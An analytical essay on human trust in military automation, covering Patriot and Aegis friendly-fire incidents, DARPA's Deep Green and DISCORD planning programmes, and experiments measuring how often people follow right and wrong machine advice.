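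Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not fully fix the problem and did not cover it in training. It also tended to place inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley had cautioned against automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He says one of the investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This is Hawley's own account, though the test results support it.

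Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong identification. Requiring a human decision did not prevent those incidents.

### The Navy's sceptics, and Iran Air 655

On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the software is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns that the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and places responsibility on the people at the consoles.

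However, scepticism about equipment does not always lead to restraint. The same manual tells crews that if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, they must assume the contact is an enemy. An Aegis crew that applied this rule to the Tornado would have judged it an enemy, as the Patriot crew did.

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. According to an analysis cited by Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

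Kahn and colleagues present this as a bias against automation. But the crew misread the machine's answer, apparently because they expected an attack, and do not seem to have weighed it and rejected it. The dates also weaken the contrast between the services, since the manual documenting the Navy's scepticism appeared three years after the Vincennes fired. The Navy may have been less sceptical in 1988 than the comparison implies, and the manual may partly reflect what the Navy learned from the disaster.

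### What the Army changed, and how long it took

The quickest change after the F/A-18 loss came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations and withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that war, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested. Hawley thinks it could have let a missile through, because crews often have too little time to ask permission. The restriction was still in force in 2017.

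Finding out what had happened took much longer. Britain published its summary after fourteen months. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes part of the delay to difficulty getting American technical data in a format British systems could use. According to a Washington Post article preserved in the AI Incident Database, the F/A-18 findings took more than twenty months because the head of US Central Command had asked for a review of them.

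In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory recommended giving soldiers effective control over firing decisions and training them to a much higher standard. The Defense Science Board recommended much the same.

The Army then wrote new software, PDB-6, and tried out a larger command team at battalion level, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. This was an attempt at double-loop learning, because the Army was questioning the assumption that two people in a van could safely run an engagement.

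The 2006 test went badly. Hawley, who evaluated the human side, saw units complete their training events without reaching the required performance. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluation centre concluded that the software required more of operators than the current training standard provided. The request to release the software nevertheless largely ignored these problems.

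By 2017 the Army had made some progress. Hawley thinks the most important change was its acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. Trainees now practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But courses were not substantially longer, operators still moved on before they became proficient, and the old mistakes came back whenever a test departed from its script. Hawley has long argued for more training and may be inclined to see the need for it, but these poor results are the best available evidence on whether the changes worked.

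No later shooting in the field settles the question. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot them down, though people at first blamed surface-to-air missiles.

### The Gettysburg, 36 years after the Vincennes

The Navy's approach failed again in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, local time. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

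Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had been down for about three hours. Houthi forces in Yemen were launching drones and missiles in response to American strikes. People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the crew then took them for cruise missiles. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

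The investigators blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This is close to an error of omission, because the equipment gave no sign that the jets were friendly and the crew took that as evidence that they were not. The crew trusted IFF on the night it failed, even though their service taught sailors to doubt it.

The organisation had earlier chances to discover these problems. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, IFF had failed repeatedly during the cruise, but nobody reported this properly up the chain of command, and those on watch that night did not know. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was protecting. One official in the group told investigators that their joint training had never left time to say that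 something wasn't working and try something else.

The investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to fire, and the Navy replaced him within weeks. The Navy also found that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships generally. More than thirty surface warships had taken part in the fighting.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) quotes the Navy's second-ranking officer as committing it to being "a learning organization". By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis faults and begun fifteen training initiatives. These are measures of performance. The Navy has not said how often crews in realistic exercises now recognise their own aircraft when IFF fails, which would be a measure of effectiveness. The investigators recommended sending their report to dozens of units, but the public version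 leaves out many of the conclusions.

### How much two systems can prove

Kahn and colleagues avoid calling either service's approach safer, and the evidence would not support a ranking. Patriot's two errors can be set against eleven engagements and 41,000 sorties, but there is no comparable count of how often Aegis crews correctly held fire. Four aircraft shot down in three conflicts are also too few for a comparison.

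The two services also had different work to do. A Patriot crew expecting ballistic missiles has good reason to automate, and an Aegis cruiser has room for a larger team than a Patriot van does. Some of what looks like Army culture may be a response to the demands of missile defence. The software also differed, as Hawley's account of the all-or-none mode shows.

Better evidence for organisational causes comes from within the Patriot case, where the mission explains less. The Army loaded a worldwide definition of anti-radiation missiles for a war against Iraq, left false alarms out of training and put novices in key posts. Ballistic missile defence required none of this, and the Army could have chosen otherwise with the same radar and launchers. The Tornado's broken transponder was a technical fault, and by the inquiry's reasoning a working one would have prevented the shooting. But transponders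 do break, and whether a crew has any other way to recognise a friendly aircraft depends on the organisation.

The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off and have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. A similar check by the Gettysburg might have shown that the fault was in the ship's own equipment, if somebody on board had compared the result with what another ship could see.

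## Deep Green: software meant to warn that a plan was failing

In July 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited companies to build Deep Green, software that would judge a brigade's whole plan while the brigade carried it out, whereas Patriot and Aegis classify one track at a time. According to Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007), the agency wanted commanders to "think ahead, identify when a plan is going awry, and help develop alternatives". The name recalled Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DARPA stopped funding Deep Green after 2011. The part with the best record of testing is a tool for drawing plans.

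### A plan as a tree

DARPA's programme manager, Colonel John Surdu, had served in the headquarters of an infantry brigade, where events often made a plan obsolete before anyone could carry it out. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, he attributes this partly to how few options a staff prepares. The staff usually writes one or two courses of action, because people cannot keep many possible outcomes in mind, and can only react when the enemy does something it did not plan for.

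Hill had already built a prototype to deal with this problem while studying for a doctorate alongside Surdu, and described it in *Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation* (2001). The prototype stored a plan as a tree. Each node was a predicted situation, and each branch was a pair of actions, one by each side, that led to the next node. A monitoring program at each node simulated the battle forward from the latest reports and compared the result with the situation in the plan. If the two differed too much, it recommended replanning. Another program determined which parts of the tree were worth the effort.

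Comparing the plan with a forecast, rather than with today's report, can give an earlier warning. On the supply road from the first section, the alert went off on day 21, after three days of 38 truckloads. On the first of those days, day 19, the garrison's reserve was still 154. Software that carried that day's shortfall forward would have predicted the threshold crossing two days in advance, but it would also have raised an alarm every time a convoy had one bad day.

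Hill tested the prototype on invented scenarios, including one in which the battle departed from every path in the plan. A simulation also produced the "actual" events. Such tests can show whether a program detects a divergence, but not whether its forecasts would match a real enemy's actions.

### From a sketch to a request for options

Commander's Associate, the first of Deep Green's three main components, let officers draw a course of action on a screen and describe it aloud, and the software turned this into a detailed plan. DARPA conceded in its solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, that "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", so it left the first draft to people. At first the software would at most add variations on the officers' ideas, but in the long run DARPA wanted both people and computers to write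 options.

The second component, Blitzkrieg, simulated how the options of all sides might play out against one another. Surdu complained that most combat models favoured the middle of the statistical curve and would give only a distribution of casualties when two forces met. Blitzkrieg was supposed to produce outcomes that differed in kind, such as one side collapsing quickly, one side breaking off and leaving the other to decide whether to pursue, or both sides withdrawing after heavy losses. It estimated how likely each outcome was and continued the simulation from each one, producing a branching graph of possible futures.

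Crystal Ball, the third component, monitored the operation, using reports from the Army's command software to recalculate how likely each future was. It also scored each future for flexibility and value to the commander. It then dropped futures that had become very unlikely, prompted the commander for new options where a bad future was becoming more likely, and flagged approaching decision points.

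On the supply road, with invented percentages, this might look as follows:

| Possible future | Likelihood on day 1 | Likelihood on day 21 | Crystal Ball's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoys get through | 60% | 30% | Keeps tracking it |
| Mines starve the garrison of supplies | 25% | 69% | Prompts the commander for options |
| Enemy destroys the bridge | 15% | 1% | Drops it |

The prompt in the second row is useful because the staff can plan the noon sweep or the switch to the mountain track before the reserve runs out. The third row is more worrying. After three quiet weeks, an attack at the bridge looks improbable, but an enemy who wants surprise will choose a place that has been quiet. If the software has dropped that future, the staff will get no warning and have no options ready. A careful designer would keep an unlikely future in the graph if it would be ruinous, and Crystal Ball's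 value score could have been used to do this.

The graph also depended on what people put into it. DARPA wanted Blitzkrieg to find feasible futures that its users did not expect, but the software built those futures from options that the staff had entered for each side. If nobody had entered a drone attack, Blitzkrieg would probably not have produced one by varying a mine-laying raid. Someone also had to define what counted as a valuable outcome. DARPA hoped that Crystal Ball would use data from an operation to learn to predict better, which would be single-loop learning.

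### Thirty minutes, then three

DARPA's first-year target was for Deep Green to analyse three options for each side and show the results in less than 30 minutes. By the end of the third year, it was to do so in three minutes.

Surdu told AFCEA that he would not know how early a warning would come until the software existed. But he named a good test, which was whether the warning came early enough to make a commander and staff more effective with the system than without it. In operation assessment, the three minutes are a measure of performance, while Surdu's test is a measure of effectiveness. If a reserve battalion needs six hours to reach the bridge, an analysis that starts five hours before the attack is too late, however fast it runs.

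### How many alarms would be true

Early warning is also of little use if most warnings are wrong. Suppose that the software checks the plan once an hour. The plan is failing in 5 per cent of the hours. The software raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those, and also in 10 per cent of the hours when the plan is sound. These rates are invented, since DARPA's budget documents give none for Deep Green. Over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the results would be:

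| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan failing | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Plan sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are true, although the software is right nine times out of ten both when the plan is failing and when it is not. As with Patriot's engagements, this is because the event the software is meant to detect is rare.

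The staff would face three or four alarms a day. If each takes an hour to check, officers spend 95 hours in six weeks investigating a sound plan. After a while they may stop checking carefully. If they ignore half the alarms at random, they will act on only 22 or 23 of the 50 failures, and the effective detection rate will fall from 90 per cent to 45 per cent.

Officers may also come to trust the absence of an alarm too much. Only 5 of the 860 hours without an alarm, about 0.6 per cent, contain a failure. In almost all of those hours, an officer who checks the plan only when there is an alarm will miss nothing, which makes the habit hard to break. The same headquarters could therefore learn both to ignore alarms and to rely on their absence, and would miss failures for both reasons.

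A detector sensitive enough to catch all 50 failures would raise the share of true alarms only from 32 to 34 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 2 per cent would raise it to 70 per cent. However, a stricter alarm usually misses more failures. If detection fell to 70 per cent, 15 failures would pass without an alarm instead of 5.

A second source of information is often a better remedy. If the garrison's quartermaster judges the supply situation from a separate ledger and is as accurate as the software, warnings on which both agree will be right 81 per cent of the time, provided their errors are independent. If the quartermaster's figures already feed the software, agreement adds little, just as the Patriot crew learned little by checking again for the missing transponder reply.

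In practice, results are also correlated from one hour to the next. A failing plan tends to go on failing, so the software may catch at ten o'clock what it missed at nine. But a wrong assumption about the enemy can set off the same false alarm every hour. The consequences of Deep Green's false alarms were minor by military standards. A mistaken alert from Patriot could launch a missile, whereas a mistaken prompt from Crystal Ball would make a staff draft an option it did not need. DARPA could therefore reasonably have accepted many false alarms from Deep Green.

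It is harder to find out afterwards which alarms were true. If the commander reinforces the road after a warning and the convoys get through, the staff cannot tell whether the reinforcement saved the plan or the plan was never in danger. The staff therefore cannot learn from operations alone how far to trust the software, but it can learn this in a wargame by playing the same battle with and without the warnings. Software that only checks conditions the staff has written, as Maven later did at US European Command, avoids part of the difficulty because an officer can trace each alert to a stated condition.

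### What DARPA built, and the test it did not report

According to Defense Industry Daily, DARPA planned to test Deep Green in two experiments per phase, about six months apart, and the second would determine whether the system had met its goals. Two defence contractors, BAE Systems and SAIC, each won a contract to develop a complete system, and DARPA hired a separate company, Applied Research Associates, to evaluate the work. DARPA had already run two experiments on an earlier program, RAID, in 2005. They compared RAID's predictions and recommendations in wargames with those of an experienced staff of four, and the organisers found the results encouraging.

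By the end of the 2009 financial year, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), Deep Green's developers had tools for sketching and speech, fast models for generating futures, and a way of evaluating those futures automatically. Monitoring a live operation was still only planned. A year later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2* (2011) reported that they had extended the monitoring, joined the components into a first prototype and held evaluation exercises in simulators with military operators, but it did not give the results.

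The decisive test would have been an exercise against people who were free to outwit the plan. DARPA postponed it by a year and then stopped mentioning it, while the money shrank:

| Date of budget report | Exercise against a "live, intelligent enemy" | Funds for 2011 | Funds for 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Planned for 2011 | $17.7 million | Not stated |
| February 2011 | Planned for 2012 | $13.7 million | $4.2 million |
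| February 2012 | Not mentioned | $5.6 million | None |

The last of these reports, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2* (2012), lists the programme as complete. Brigade and battalion versions could now coordinate with each other, and the software covered counter-insurgency, where the Hamlet Evaluation System had shown how hard it is to score even current conditions. DARPA had held "virtual field exercises", although a year earlier it had planned live ones as well. It said that Deep Green had radically reduced planning time and that its technologies had gone to the Army, but did not say which ones.

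The description of the programme also changed. The 2010 and 2011 reports state that Deep Green generates many futures and predicts the likelihood of each. The 2012 report omits this but keeps the phrase about identifying a plan that is going awry. An editor may have shortened the text because the programme had finished. Still, the budget reports contain no evidence that the warnings came early enough to help or were usually right.

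One of SAIC's subcontractors, the USC Information Sciences Institute, tested warnings in a game. *Beyond Chess* describes the institute's Arena War, a digital free-for-all in which the last survivor wins. A player entered a plan and some expectations about the opponents. At fixed intervals, the software looked ahead for threats to the player's pieces and, according to the institute, found them soon enough for the player to respond. The researchers knew that, unlike in chess, military units move continuously and a commander sees only some of them. Arena War dealt with the continuous movement but did not test late or false reports from a real headquarters. The institute acknowledged that many problems remained.

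Developers working on BAE's version built a display that showed how well their software tracked a battle through the graph of futures, and they used it to improve the tracking. A useful warning requires good tracking, but this work does not show whether a staff would have done better with such a warning.

### Sketch-Thru-Plan, the part with results

The company Adapx developed Sketch-Thru-Plan between 2009 and 2011 as Deep Green's planning interface. An officer draws a line or a point on a digital map while saying, for example, "hostile mechanized infantry platoon", and the software places the correct military symbol. If the map shows a supply unit beside a supply route, the software can also suggest a resupply mission, which the officer accepts or corrects. The developers did not try to make it plan automatically.

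An outside evaluator tested the underlying technology in 2008. It correctly identified 73 per cent of 172 military symbols at the first attempt from sketches alone, compared with 57 per cent for its closest rival in the programme. Accuracy rose to 96 per cent when users could speak as well as draw. It stayed at about 94 per cent in two kinds of noisy moving vehicle, though only two people took part.

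Between 2011 and 2013, the Army invited 126 soldiers to try the interface after half an hour of training, and on average they preferred it to the command software they knew. In January 2013, twelve of these soldiers, all experienced users of Command Post of the Future, the Army's main command software, entered the same course of action in that system and in Sketch-Thru-Plan. The order varied, to control for the advantage of doing a task a second time. They placed units and other symbols 235 per cent faster with Sketch-Thru-Plan. The sample is small and the developers ran the training, but a gap that large in favour of an unfamiliar system is hard to dismiss. In a separate exercise, planners who had worked in PowerPoint alongside a team with Sketch-Thru-Plan asked to use the new tool next time.

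Army and Marine Corps organisations then adopted it for experiments, simulation and planning exercises. Wider use was harder because the Pentagon sets the budgets of its main programmes years ahead, and a new tool has to displace something already in the budget.

All these results concern how quickly and easily officers can enter a plan, not whether the plans were better. Sketch-Thru-Plan did not monitor operations, as Crystal Ball was meant to, but it could have helped with monitoring indirectly. A staff that can draw an enemy option in a minute may enter ten instead of two, which would leave fewer gaps in the graph of futures.

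### DISCORD

In May 2026 DARPA requested proposals for a programme with a similar aim. DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) describes an engine that would combine live sensor data with detailed simulation and generate new tactics as conditions change. Like Blitzkrieg, it is meant to offer a commander a range of distinct options instead of a single best answer. DARPA also wants strategies that an adversary cannot "poison, stymie, or accurately predict", which is reasonable because the enemy may be able to feed false data to the sensors.

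DISCORD's engine would produce the first options, which Deep Green's officers would have drawn themselves. Language models have already produced such options in trials with officers. The solicitation notice on FedOps calls for explainable outcomes that commanders can validate. An explanation can help an officer spot a bad assumption, but it doesn't show how often the engine is wrong.

That would require the kind of contest DARPA planned for Deep Green but never reported. There may be room for one, since a machine-written summary of the solicitation, G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)*, lists "live adaptation experimentation" as one of three technical areas, alongside the engine and human-machine teaming. The programme is due to last 24 months and proposals closed in July 2026, so full results are unlikely before the second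 half of 2028.

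## Experiments on when people defer to machine advice

DARPA's budget reports do not show whether officers heeded Deep Green's warnings, or whether they were right to. Researchers have studied the same behaviour in simpler settings, usually by giving people a task with a known answer and then advice that is sometimes wrong. Some found that people trusted machines too much, and others that they trusted them too little. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things.

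### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge from the shapes of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

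Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' answers to questions about their knowledge and experience of AI into a score from 0 to 1. The estimated chance that someone would switch answers after advice from the AI was 20 per cent at the lowest score, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the highest. They compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. On this view, novices distrust AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

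The evidence about experts is limited. According to the published coefficients, the 16 per cent figure is the prediction for a score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.9, where the same curve predicts about 19 per cent. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, in the range where the fitted curve shows switching still increasing with experience.

Switching was also not necessarily a mistake. Participants had identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50 per cent, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

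### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Researchers separate justified reliance from over-reliance by comparing how often people switch to correct advice and how often to wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn made a similar comparison for participants who had done badly during practice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches after AI advice were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This is better evidence for the value of experience than the curve is.

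In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main test used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

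The paper also gives lower rates for the same kind of error, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The denominator matters even more for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds. Only about half the advice was correct, so this would mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Most of these cadets had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change, since they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

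The lower rate of over-reliance is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit military education and exposure to AI, but participants' AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task than the matched civilians, who got 52 per cent right during practice. The statistical model adjusts for skill but cannot adjust for effort, and the cadets may have taken the task more seriously.

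### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

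In a laboratory experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles, some with access to a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone.

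The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People often reach the same wrong answers without help, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large.

A second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. The limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice (72 per cent did so with the limit and 75 per cent without it), and it made them less likely to follow right advice (67 per cent with the limit and 80 per cent without it). The drop was larger for right advice than for wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

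When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, they found that time pressure tripled the odds of "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, applies this result to war. The odds compare people who followed a wrong AI answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle. They leave out people who rejected the wrong answer but then made a different mistake, whose share rose to about 14 per cent under time pressure. Time pressure seems mainly to have made people worse at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. The estimated tripling is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

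Time pressure can make deferring more reasonable. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. People working unaided solved 33 per cent, so relying on the chatbot would improve results if it were right more than about 35 per cent of the time. Without the limit, it would have to be right about 44 per cent of the time. These thresholds are based on counting every mistake as equally serious, which would be a poor assumption for an air-defence crew. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the university's own summary, also accepts that deferring can be rational on well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate than people.

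### A worked example of better reliance

In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid about half of the participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These are the rates at which people followed the chatbot after consulting it:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference, in points |
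|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

If each group received 100 right and 100 wrong recommendations, the unpaid group would follow 168 of the 200 (84 per cent) and the paid group 150 (75 per cent). The paid group would accept about 5 more right recommendations and reject about 22 more wrong ones, but a manager who tracked only the acceptance rate might conclude that the group had become averse to the machine.

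However, the paid group also did much better without the chatbot, solving 64 per cent of the puzzles compared with 42 per cent. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group's accuracy was 45.5 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the unpaid group. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group, relative to working alone. Pay and feedback made people more discerning, but their accuracy also had further to fall when they followed wrong advice, because they did better on their own.

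### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting aid

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real system that recommends targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

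This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine to a colleague, but it does not rule out that they trust both too much. If half of all recommendations were wrong, and soldiers approved 70 per cent of those from officers and 60 per cent of those from software, they would show algorithm aversion and still approve many bad strikes.

At West Point, whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference. The contrast with the aircraft game may be partly due to the stakes, since participants in that game did not have to weigh civilian deaths.

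Studies of more senior officers have mostly asked about their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Kahn and colleagues summarise this research as showing that officers trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how it should be used and overseen. Officers who favour close oversight in a survey may still skip it when they are tired.

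### Remedies and their cost in time

In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw recommends that people who want to protect their own skills decide before seeing the advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did so, taking at most ten seconds, and some still switched to wrong answers they could have checked. Because nobody saw the advice first, these experiments cannot measure the benefit of deciding beforehand. Deciding first takes an officer seconds when labelling an aircraft, but a staff may need hours to draft its own course of action. Recording the first answer also lets a headquarters check who switched and whether they should have.

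Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the abstract of the Israeli study, which credits explanations with reducing aversion and encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. The measured benefit, by Shereshevsky's account, is that the gap between software and human officers disappeared. That would be an improvement if the software deserved as much trust as the officers. However, explanations do not reliably expose errors. Shaw and Nave's chatbot also gave justifications for its wrong answers, and people followed most of them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Explanations also take time to read and, if the officer takes them seriously, to check. Shereshevsky gives no figure for either.

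**Confidence displays.** The descriptions of the adviser in the aircraft experiments were a crude form of confidence display. Across the nine countries, describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had that description, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so relying on the description could not improve anyone's accuracy. The cadets' response would be sensible in a real headquarters only if the tests were conducted honestly and resembled the operation. Such a label takes seconds to read, but a display that gave a confidence rating for each recommendation could be more useful, provided that the ratings were lower when the recommendations were wrong.

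Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to testing whether training on a machine's failures helps people reject wrong advice, because participants learned at once when they had followed a bad answer. The rate at which they rejected wrong advice rose from 20 to 42 per cent, but they received pay and feedback together, so either could have produced the gain. Giving feedback after each puzzle takes a moment, whereas a military staff needs an exercise in which the organisers know the right answers, and preparing one may take days. The experiment also did not test whether the benefit lasted after the feedback stopped. The Army's experience with Patriot crews gives reason to doubt that it would, because the crews repeated old mistakes whenever a test departed from its script.

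**Forced checks.** Software can refuse an approval until the officer has consulted another source, which has to be independent of the software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as showing that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, but they do not say how large the benefit is. If a headquarters receives 100 recommendations a day and each check takes five minutes, checking takes more than eight hours. If five of the recommendations are wrong and the checks catch them all, that is 100 minutes of checking for each error caught. That time would be well spent on a missile strike but wasted on a choice between two equally good parking areas, so whether a check is required should depend on the consequences of a mistake.

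### When a better system is more dangerous

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, takes up an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People keep watching a system that fails often, but their attention drifts once failures become rare, and they miss the ones that remain.

A more accurate system can let more errors through if staff check it less carefully. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and staff catch 60, so 40 get through. If a better version makes only 50 errors but staff relax and catch just 5, 45 get through. If staff had caught only 20 of the original 100, as Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants roughly did, 80 would have got through, and the better version would be safer even if nobody checked it. Halving the number of errors can let more through only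 if staff were catching more than half of them before, so the risk is greater for vigilant staff than for careless ones.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy increases automation bias, and quote experimental support from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. Participants made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. However, the two kinds of automation also differed in consistency, and a system that is sometimes visibly bad may keep people alert even if its average accuracy is high. The result also does not show that the less accurate system leads to better decisions overall.

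Pfaff also worries that cognitive skills will decay as machines take over the work, and may be too hard to regain when a staff needs them. He offers no military data for this argument. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Endoscopists and staff officers do different work, but both need practice at judging unclear evidence. A headquarters that always plans with the software could easily overlook a loss of skill, because it never measures how well it plans unaided. Skill decay would also weaken several of the remedies above, including deciding first, which helps little if an officer can no longer produce a decent first answer.

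### From volunteers to a staff under fire

The percentages from these experiments are unlikely to apply to a headquarters. About half of the advice was wrong, and a command would soon switch off a system that inaccurate. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate automation, a staff that had used a good system for months might follow a larger share of its rare errors than the volunteers did. Military training could have the opposite effect, as it may have done at West Point. But cadets have not yet commanded troops, and a short online exercise involves no fatigue or fear of being shelled.

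Some laboratory details matter less than one might expect. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated the task of telling enemy fighters from civilians. Trust in a robot's advice did not depend on whether the robot was physically present or appeared on a screen. Differences between conditions are more likely than exact rates to hold outside the laboratory. The Pennsylvania volunteers got better at rejecting wrong advice when they learned quickly which advice had been wrong, and trained officers probably would too.

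Rank and procedure could change these results. The volunteers decided alone and could overrule the machine without explaining themselves to a superior. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might instruct soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who then acted on a wrong recommendation would be following procedure, so training the soldier to be more sceptical would not remove the cause.

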